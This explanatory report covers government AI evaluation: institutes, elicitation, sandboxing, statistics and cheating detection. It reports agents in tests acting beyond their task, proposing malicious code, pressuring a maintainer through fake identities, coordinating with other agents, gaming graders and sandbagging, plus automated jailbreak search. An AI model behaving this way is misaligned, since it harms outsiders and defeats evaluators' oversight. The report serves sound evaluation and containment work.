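# The skills government AI evaluators need, and how institutes recruit and train them

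## Who tests AI models for governments and what the work involves

A government AI evaluator tests AI models on behalf of a state and reports what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. Evaluators mainly look for abilities relevant to national security, such as helping someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Most evaluators work in public institutes that governments have set up since late 2023. They test private companies' models, often before release (pre-deployment evaluation), and rely on outside organisations for some of the expertise and test material.

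### The government institutes

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its website gives its mission as equipping governments with a "scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, added a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start. Even so, the announcement settled which specialists the institute needs most, though the institute still runs large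 experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

The AI Security Institute has no power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the arrangement as dependent on the companies' goodwill and under threat. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to contribute expertise to industry standards and says it does not want to mandate requirements.

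The US centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it six tasks:

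- write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- assess American and foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
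- coordinate testing with other federal agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against regulation it considers burdensome.

By late October 2026 the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers all executive departments, though some still use the old term (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The centre's official page states its 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

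A bigger change to the centre's position came in June 2026, when an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", while the Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted on setting up the process. The order also calls for a voluntary framework for early access to covered models. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed an account from unnamed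 people that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. If so, the instruction did not cover every report, because the centre has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released six days after Hsiao's article.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis for testing models. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model itself to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to test the model, request access to it, including its source code, and fine a company that fails to provide that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to the UK institute in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

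### Outside evaluators

All of these bodies work with outside organisations. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the US centre's partners under research and data agreements, which include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats; the research organisation RAND; and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers and governments. (An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running programs or browsing the web.) Such agreements give the centre private tests written by others. The UK institute names Gray Swan, a security company, as a possible collaborator for its red team, the staff who attack models as an adversary would.

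### One evaluation from start to finish

DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI and the US centre published in October 2026, illustrates most of the stages of an evaluation. The account below comes largely from Scale staff interviewed for FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), so Scale is describing its own product. Other government tests provide examples of the stages on which DualChem offers no detail.

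Testing starts with choosing a threat. When Scale asked officials which area of national security to start with, they picked chemistry. Choosing well requires knowing what attackers want and where they get stuck, and the people who know this work mostly in defence, intelligence and health agencies. The US centre draws on their knowledge through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST lists the other members as the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

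The next job is to turn the threat into tasks that a model can pass or fail. Experts compiled 600 questions for DualChem on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry tests had asked for plainly harmful things, but these questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could yield a useful material or a dangerous one and the wording doesn't state the purpose. Scale also kept the questions secret, because a model trained on them can score well from memory. Writing such questions requires both a chemist and someone who understands how tests go wrong. Tests of agents need a setting as well as questions. To see whether hidden instructions could hijack an AI assistant, the US centre built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

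Evaluators can have two basic kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary customer does. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the computations it performs to produce an answer. Testing a model with a set of questions like DualChem requires only black-box access. White-box access lets evaluators retrain a model or look for signs of concealed behaviour. Anyone can have white-box access to open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. The UK institute has found that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an evaluator who studies only open models is studying roughly the previous generation.

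Government testers have to negotiate access to the newest closed models. By March 2026 the US centre had three memoranda of understanding with leading companies. According to NIST, they provide for access before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the company's terms of service. The waiver lets testers "jailbreak" a model (find inputs that get past its safeguards) without breaching those terms. This work requires lawyers, as well as staff whom companies trust with trade secrets. The framework that the White House ordered in June 2026 envisages up to 30 days of government access before a covered model goes to other trusted partners, so testers would have to produce any results meant to inform that step within that period.

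Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester wrote a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon. Similarly, a model's safeguards may hold in a test only because the tester's attacks were weak. NIST warns that security benchmarks (standard sets of test items) often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. The US centre therefore built an automated system that uses an evolutionary method to search for attacks, keeping the more successful attempts and varying them, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. Testers doing this work need practical experience of how models respond to prompts and tools, and the persistence of an attacker.

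Strong elicitation makes a test more dangerous to run. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people, well outside their task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then restricted internet access, began to monitor runs as they happened and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. Running such tests safely requires the skills of a security engineer, which a good chemist or statistician may not have.

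Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scorers have to decide what counts as a correct answer and whether the model reached it without cheating. The US centre has published research on agents that cheat in standardised tests to raise their scores. A scorer who checks only the final answer would credit these agents with an ability they haven't shown.

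Interpreting the scores is a separate problem. The DualChem team also compared the models' assessments of risk with those of experts, and found large differences. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the biggest surprise was how often models marked a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. She had expected models to refuse when risk was high and benefit low, but did not find that pattern. This is useful evidence about safeguards, but weaker evidence about "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows, which the team also wanted to study. A model's accuracy on 600 questions does not by itself show how much further a novice would get in a laboratory. To measure that directly, a researcher would have to compare people who use the model with people who do not. Recognising the difference between accuracy and uplift takes research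 judgement, and an official who reads only the headline percentage is likely to miss it.

The last stage is to report the findings to people who can act on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that government has to analyse the report and make the policy decisions itself. The UK red team sends its findings to the companies concerned, senior British officials and other governments, who each have different decisions to make. A company needs enough technical detail to repair a safeguard, while a minister needs a page or two on how serious the problem is and how sure the testers are. The institute's leaders also write to the head of government, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

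### Research scientists and research engineers

No single profession trains people for all of this, so institutes build teams. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026, sets out the main division of technical work, which is between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists "typically lead technical direction", which means they pick the questions, design the experiments and take responsibility for the conclusions. The institute usually looks for a strong publication record as evidence that they can do this. Research engineers lead execution by building the systems and code that let the experiments run at scale. They are responsible for reliability, speed and reproducibility, meaning that someone else can repeat the test and get the same result.

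In a project like DualChem, a scientist would have to defend the claim that the questions measure something relevant to chemical weapons. An engineer would have to make sure all 30 models were tested under the same conditions, so that differences in scores come from the models and not from a connection that broke halfway through a run.

The two roles overlap in practice. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that staff can combine the roles or alternate between them, and it lists the same desired experience for everyone, including published research and clean, documented code. The August incident suggests a reason to keep the roles closely linked. Giving agents internet access was a scientific choice about how realistic to make the experiment, while limiting and monitoring that access was an engineering problem. The institute had to revise both before continuing.

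### Skill, qualification and capacity

Discussions of whether a government "has the expertise" to test AI tend to confuse skills with qualifications. A skill is something a person can do, such as finding a jailbreak or spotting that a test measures recall when it should measure reasoning. A qualification is documented evidence of ability, such as a degree, a certificate or a list of publications. A gifted attacker of AI systems may have no formal credentials, and a well-published researcher may never have tested a safeguard. The AI Security Institute asks candidates for a publication record and also gives them technical tests, which provides some evidence of both.

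An organisation's capacity is what it can deliver with its people, computing power, security arrangements and access to models. It can change while everyone's skills stay the same. When the UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026, its staff were as skilled as before, but it could not run those tests until it had rebuilt the environment they ran in. An institute would lose capacity too if a company withdrew early access to its models. Capacity can also come from outside, as when the US centre gained a chemistry test by working with Scale, without having to hire all the chemists who wrote it.

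## Engineering skill for building and running tests

Machine-learning engineering for evaluation means building software that tests a model, running the test the same way each time, and controlling what the model does during the test. Much of it is ordinary software engineering, applied to a product that someone else built and that behaves differently from run to run. In an advertisement for research engineers, the AI Security Institute (AISI) requires experience maintaining complex codebases, using a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch (a library for building and running neural networks), and running machine-learning experiments at scale. Applicants also need a record of testing and documenting their code so that other people can reproduce the results.

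Engineers who train a leading model must split an enormous computation across thousands of chips, keep it running for weeks and recover when hardware fails. Testing models takes different skills, and AISI lists experience of distributed training only as desirable. Its engineers have to work with models from many companies, each with its own interface, and test them all in the same way. The companies also change those interfaces. One example task in AISI's *Software Engineer* advertisement is to help test a leading model by fixing faults that appear when the company updates its software.

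Bugs can also be harder to notice in testing than in training. A training bug tends to make the model visibly worse, so the company will look for the cause, but a faulty test can still produce a plausible score. For example, if the test software misreads the format of a model's answers, the model gets a low score and nothing else seems wrong. An evaluator's engineer therefore has to distrust results even when the software reports no error.

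### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the software and working methods behind its tests. According to AISI, every team that attempted serious evaluation before then had built most of this from scratch, and few had written any of it down. The Playbook divides the work into five layers: Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale.

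Evaluate is the layer where engineers write and score the tests. Its main tool is Inspect, a free software framework that AISI released in May 2024 and that trainers also teach with. Engineers use Inspect to set out the steps of a test, run it on several models, score the results and keep a detailed log of each run. Engineers at this layer must be able to write clean Python (the language Inspect uses), make one task run fairly on different companies' models, and handle agents that take many steps before answering.

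A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds more than 200 ready-made tests, so running a standard benchmark is now fairly easy. The harder skills are writing a new test and noticing when an old one has stopped working properly. Other evaluators also depend on Inspect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on top of it. AISI chose these examples to promote its own product, but Apollo probably wouldn't have given up working software without good reason.

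The Isolate layer covers containment. To prevent damage, an agent that can write and run programs needs to run them in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits a model's access to outside systems. An engineer has to decide how strict the isolation must be for a particular test and then check that it works, because agents are good at finding gaps. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

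Connect is a shared system that passes researchers' requests to the companies whose models they use, so the institute can see who asked which model for what and can cap the cost. Building it takes experience with access keys, logging and budgets. It also takes some tact, because researchers will look for a way around any system that slows them down.

The Run layer provides researchers with a machine, data, computing power and a way to turn a finished experiment into a working application. It depends on engineers who know cloud services (computing rented in someone else's data centre) and can describe a whole system in code, so that a colleague can rebuild it exactly. They also have to find the wrong settings that build up in any large system. In July 2026 AISI published a case study in which it used leading models to search its own platform for such settings.

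The last of the five layers is scale, which involves hosting the largest open-weight models in-house on supercomputer-scale hardware. This layer is the closest to the engineering done inside an AI company, because a very large model has to run across many chips at once. The institute needs engineers with this skill if it wants to retrain the largest open models or examine their internals without renting them from someone else.

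A lone researcher can adopt a single component of the Playbook, and a new institute can use all five layers as a blueprint, though its staff still have to decide how to use the software in each test. AISI showed the Playbook to the ten-member international network of government institutes at a meeting in Seoul in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

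### Elicitation step by step

Elicitation involves many such decisions. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and evaluators' methods differ in detail. The work usually includes these steps:

1. Get a suitable version of the model. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top, so a test of the public version may measure the refusals. AISI can have some of the filters switched off because the companies trust it as a tester.
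2. Check the task. Someone has to confirm that the intended solution works with the tools the model will have.
3. Write the prompt. The model needs to know the goal, the tools, the rules and the form its answer should take.
4. Build the scaffold. This software lets the model run commands, see the results, keep notes and recover from mistakes.
5. Train the model further, if access allows. A short period of extra training on similar tasks can bring out an ability that prompts alone do not.
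6. Set the budget. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They can spend it on one long attempt or on several shorter ones.
7. Read the transcripts, fix what went wrong and run the test again. The final score should come from tasks that the team didn't use while tuning the set-up, or the team may have fitted its methods to those particular questions.

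Evaluators capped test budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. In March 2026, AISI explained in work with the security company Irregular that these caps did little harm for a long time. Models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from errors, so extra budget mostly added cost.

That has changed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports tests of the same models with small and large token budgets. For hacking tasks, the institute measured each model's "80% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14.

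A low token cap affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed cap therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts off long ones, which are often the ones a security official most wants to know about. In AISI's set of narrow hacking challenges, the agent solved about 8% of the tasks only when it could use at least 10 million tokens.

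The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An engineer may choose the budget to save money, but that choice also changes what a minister is told about how quickly hacking ability is growing.

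More computing does not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. It has tested the link with human working time only in hacking and software tasks. An engineer has to find out where scores level off in each field.

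### When a model fails a task

One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 2.5 million tokens to attack it and the agent fails. The evaluator might report that the model can't carry out a long cyber-attack. That conclusion would be unreliable, because some models that AISI tested completed the network with more than 30 million tokens, though none did with fewer. Without those results, the evaluator would have to work out what the failure meant.

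When a model fails a task, evaluators should read the transcript first, because it may show that the model never really attempted the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, in which staff found refusals and faulty tools as well as real failures by the models. A refusal or a faulty tool is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, since refusals reflect its safeguards and faulty tools reflect the evaluator's work.

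If the agent did try, the evaluator should check whether it was still making progress when the tokens ran out or had spent hours repeating the same mistake. Raising the token budget in stages helps to distinguish the two. If the score keeps climbing, the evaluator stopped too early. If it levels off, the evaluator should next try changing the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, because a model can also get stuck when it has no way to save its notes.

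If the score stays flat after all that, the transcripts show no faults and a second team gets the same result, the evaluator has good grounds for saying that the model lacks the ability. That claim still covers only the methods and budgets that the teams tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failure does not set an upper bound in the same way.

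Evaluators need to check successes too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model may also hold back on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, and a larger budget won't necessarily expose this.

Evaluators can decide how hard to push a model by matching their effort to the threat. Without some limit, they could never report that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm, since someone could always say that a cleverer prompt would have worked. If the threat is a lone criminal with a small budget, evaluators should try at least as hard as that criminal would. If it is a hostile state, the test needs far more money and skill. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", below which a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, by checking whether larger budgets still extend what the model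 can do. These budgets will need regular review, because tokens get cheaper and an attack that only a state can afford this year may later be within a criminal's means.

An evaluator can often find out whether a failure was the model's or their own, but only if they keep good records and have the time and money to run the test again. Readers can't tell from a score alone, so a useful report of a failure states the model version, the tools, the budget and whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

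### Containment and the incident of July 2026

During elicitation, evaluators remove filters, add tools and let the agent run for longer, so they need the skill to keep it within set limits. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that it did not have enough of this skill.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine exercise to compare a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with an older one. The institute ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the companies' filters against cyber misuse were off.

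On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network used to hide the origin of traffic. The team checked the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

A review of the 122 runs then found 19 actions outside the task, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented online identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the harmful code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left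 behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

The agents misused internet access that the testers had left open to them, and none tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had done a good deal of work on escapes, including a March 2026 benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their containers, but a stronger container would not have prevented this misuse.

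AISI's own explanation points to several skills that were missing or that nobody applied in time:

- Threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might do harm and how. The testers saw internet access as a way to fetch tools and did not foresee that an agent would turn it on real people.
- Judgement about when an old decision has expired. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with weaker models and, as it admits, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as they improved.
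- Live monitoring. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation as it ran.
- Checking the task. In a number of runs, faults in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits.

The second explanation seems the most important to me, because AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

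Its engineers knew how to build the controls, but nobody had insisted on them for this test. The response to the alert, by contrast, was fast and competent.

The task faults don't explain every case, because in some runs the agent went outside the task even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI went on to study why, and AISI (2026) treats part of the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably respect the limits it had been given. Engineers can't wait for the companies to solve that problem, and AISI concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. There is little reason to expect newer models to behave better, since AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

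The AI Security Institute resumed most testing around 1 October, after changing its approach to internet access, monitoring and test design. Internet access had been the default in this kind of work, but staff must now justify it for each test. The institute also said it had improved how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations.

AISI described the changes as a first phase. In August, it had also promised to search past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and to work with METR on an independent review.

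Other evaluators had similar trouble. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) explains that its staff invented a company name for a test without realising it matched a real internet domain. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and blamed a misconfigured environment run by a third party. According to Reuters, the company then paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks. Poor containment by one evaluator can therefore lead to others losing access. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three later events, in October, in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff.

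Governments have since begun to publish guidance on competent containment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation through to public reporting, including testing the monitors themselves, preserving evidence and verifying containment before any restart. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to give agents few permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. That warning applies to the July incident, in which AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. The instruction would have been worth including, but testers could not have counted on the agents to follow it.

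### What the institute asks of its engineers

According to AISI's job advertisements, software engineers in its Core Technology team build the shared platform, which consists of Inspect, the systems that run tests at scale and the hosting of open-weight models. An engineer might add a feature to a sandbox, support a new kind of model or design special infrastructure for a single research project. AISI selects engineers for their ability to write production-quality code, work quickly, use Python, communicate and work in a team. Experience with cloud systems, cybersecurity or running machine-learning models helps an applicant, but AISI does not list it as a requirement.

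AISI also puts general engineering first when hiring security engineers. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) asks for someone who writes good code quickly, can build cloud systems and "thinks adversarially". Applicants need not be career security specialists. AISI says it cares more about "engineering ability, security instinct, and trajectory than a long security CV", and expects recruits to deepen their knowledge of security on the job.

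In an earlier advertisement, from 2025, AISI instead asked for deep experience of Amazon's cloud service, especially its security and identity systems. That post may have been more senior. That September, AISI (2025) told applicants it was founding its security engineering team, and a new team needs a few experienced people before it can train others.

The preference is reasonable because few people can have had a long career in containing AI agents, and much of the work is building safe settings into the platform so that researchers get them by default. A strong programmer can learn to do that, while someone who has spent years writing security policy may not be able to.

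The July incident is some evidence on the other side. Applications for the security post closed on 19 July, nine days before the alert, and its duties included threat modelling for new evaluations and detection tailored to them. AISI had evidently seen the need for those skills, but recruits who learn on the job take time to become useful. The advertisement says the security team favours "enablement over gatekeeping", which suits researchers who need to work quickly, but in July AISI needed someone with enough experience and authority to refuse an agent open access to the internet.

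## Measurement and statistics

Measurement skill is the ability to decide what a test score is evidence of, how uncertain the score is, and whether the test was valid. Engineers produce the score by making the test run, treating every model alike and logging what happened. Someone with measurement skill then judges whether the score supports the claim the institute wants to make. In the DualChem project, an engineer could confirm that the best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Someone with measurement skill would need to judge whether the model would do as well on other questions about the same chemistry, and whether the result bears on chemical weapons at all. CAISI, the US centre, has recruited for this skill, advertising in *Apply on USAJobs* for a research scientist with "expertise in evaluation methods".

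### What a test measures

Evaluators take much of their vocabulary from psychology, where researchers also test things they can't observe directly. A construct is the ability a tester wants to measure. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about that construct. In its guide *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to define the construct before they choose a test, to state what the definition leaves out, and to explain why the tasks represent the construct. Defining the construct first matters because a team that has already seen the scores can usually find a description to fit them.

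A test can be hard, popular and well built but still have poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle large numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks reviewed in the paper required answers in a set format, and a model may score poorly on these because it has trouble with the format.

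Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, also threatens validity. Scale kept the DualChem questions secret for this reason. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

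The US centre has drafted a separate guide for uplift, which tests of the model alone can't measure. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

### Stating the statistical model

An evaluator who reports a score with a margin of error has made assumptions about how the results arose, often without writing them down. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, published by NIST in February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that evaluators should state those assumptions as an explicit statistical model, meaning a description of where the variation in the scores comes from. An evaluator would state, for example, whether they treat the questions as a sample from a larger set.

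The report's main distinction is between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, which evaluators often present as one quantity. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider class of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show a difference in generalized accuracy.

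Either quantity can be the right one to estimate. A company checking whether an update has broken anything may care only about a fixed set of questions. A security official nearly always needs an estimate for the wider class, because a real attacker won't be limited to the questions the evaluator chose.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. They tried it on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions fitted the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals.

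The method also provided information about the tests themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. On two sets of tasks from another benchmark, the models averaged about 83% on each, but their answers to any one question were more consistent on the set about tables of data than on the set about formal logic, a difference the averages don't show. The method requires more assumptions, though the analyst can check some of them against the data.

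### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts each of 50 tasks ten times and succeeds in 200 of the 500 attempts, or 40%. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test of this kind, with 40 hacking tasks and ten runs of each.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. If all 500 attempts were independent, it would be the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 500, or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the evaluator would report 40% plus or minus about 4 points.

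Attempts at the same task are usually not independent. If a model tries 50 tasks ten times each, and solves 20 of them every time and the other 30 never, it scores 40%, and the attempts after the first at each task add no information. A second model with a 40% chance of success on every attempt at every task also scores about 40%, but each of its attempts adds information. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and statisticians describe where with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

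With m attempts per task, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Kish in 1965 on people sampled within neighbourhoods. With 10 attempts per task and a ρ of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5, from 2.2 points to 5.1, and the 95% interval widens from about ±4 points to about ±10. The 500 attempts carry roughly as much information as 91 independent ones.

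A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times per question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. Correlations in that range would give a standard error of about 4 to 6 points in the example. Even people who study this mistake can easily make it. The same paper first gives the formula for independent attempts for building confidence intervals, and later derives a formula that allows for differences between tasks.

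Raising the number of attempts per task from ten to 100 would cut the standard error only from 5.1 points to 4.9, whereas attempting 500 different tasks once each would cut it to 2.2. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise evaluators with a fixed budget to use as many different tasks as they have before repeating any.

Suppose a second model scores 50% on the same 50 tasks, again with ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5. Whether its 10-point lead counts as real depends on what the evaluator assumes and wants to know.

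| Assumption or question | Standard error of the 40% score | 95% interval for the 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 2.2 points | 4 to 16 |
| Only these 50 tasks matter | 1.5 points | 6 to 14 |
| Wider class of tasks, the two models' results treated as unrelated | 5.1 points | −4 to 24 |
| Wider class of tasks, results compared task by task | 5.1 points | 2 to 18 |

An evaluator who treats every attempt as independent would conclude that the second model is clearly better. That is correct for these particular tasks, and the evaluator has even overstated the uncertainty. For the wider class of tasks, however, the simple comparison does not rule out that the second model is no better, or slightly worse.

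The last row shows how a skilled analyst can recover some of the lost precision by comparing the two models task by task. Both models attempted the same tasks, so if they tend to do badly on the same ones, much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. The row assumes that the models' success rates on individual tasks correlate at 0.8. At 0.5, the interval would just include zero. Readers can't do this calculation from two published averages, which is a good reason to publish results for each task.

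Repeated grading has the same weakness as repeated attempts. Evaluators often use a language model to mark answers, and may have it mark each answer several times to make the grade more reliable. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a 2025 paper, reports that on one test, ten ratings from the same AI grader provided less information than two independent ratings. If the grader misinterprets a question, it will probably repeat the error in every rating. The international network's guide therefore tells evaluators to check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

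These intervals don't account for the possibility that the test is invalid. If an agent found the answers online, a larger sample would make its score more precise, but the score still wouldn't measure the ability the test was designed to measure.

### How the US centre found agents cheating

In December 2025 the US centre published the results of a search for cheating in its past agent tests. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, so a model can cheat without breaking a written rule. The centre did not try to judge whether the model knew it was cheating.

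One classification divides cheating by AI agents into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, some agents searched the internet for walkthroughs and copied the secret string that proves success. This can happen even if the task is newer than the model, so keeping the answers out of the training data doesn't prevent it.

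In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. The centre's version of CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a specified software flaw, and the scorer checks for an effect on the target server. On a task where the server had to stop responding, GPT-4o flooded it with random data until it did. The scorer recorded a success, although this did not show whether the model could exploit the flaw.

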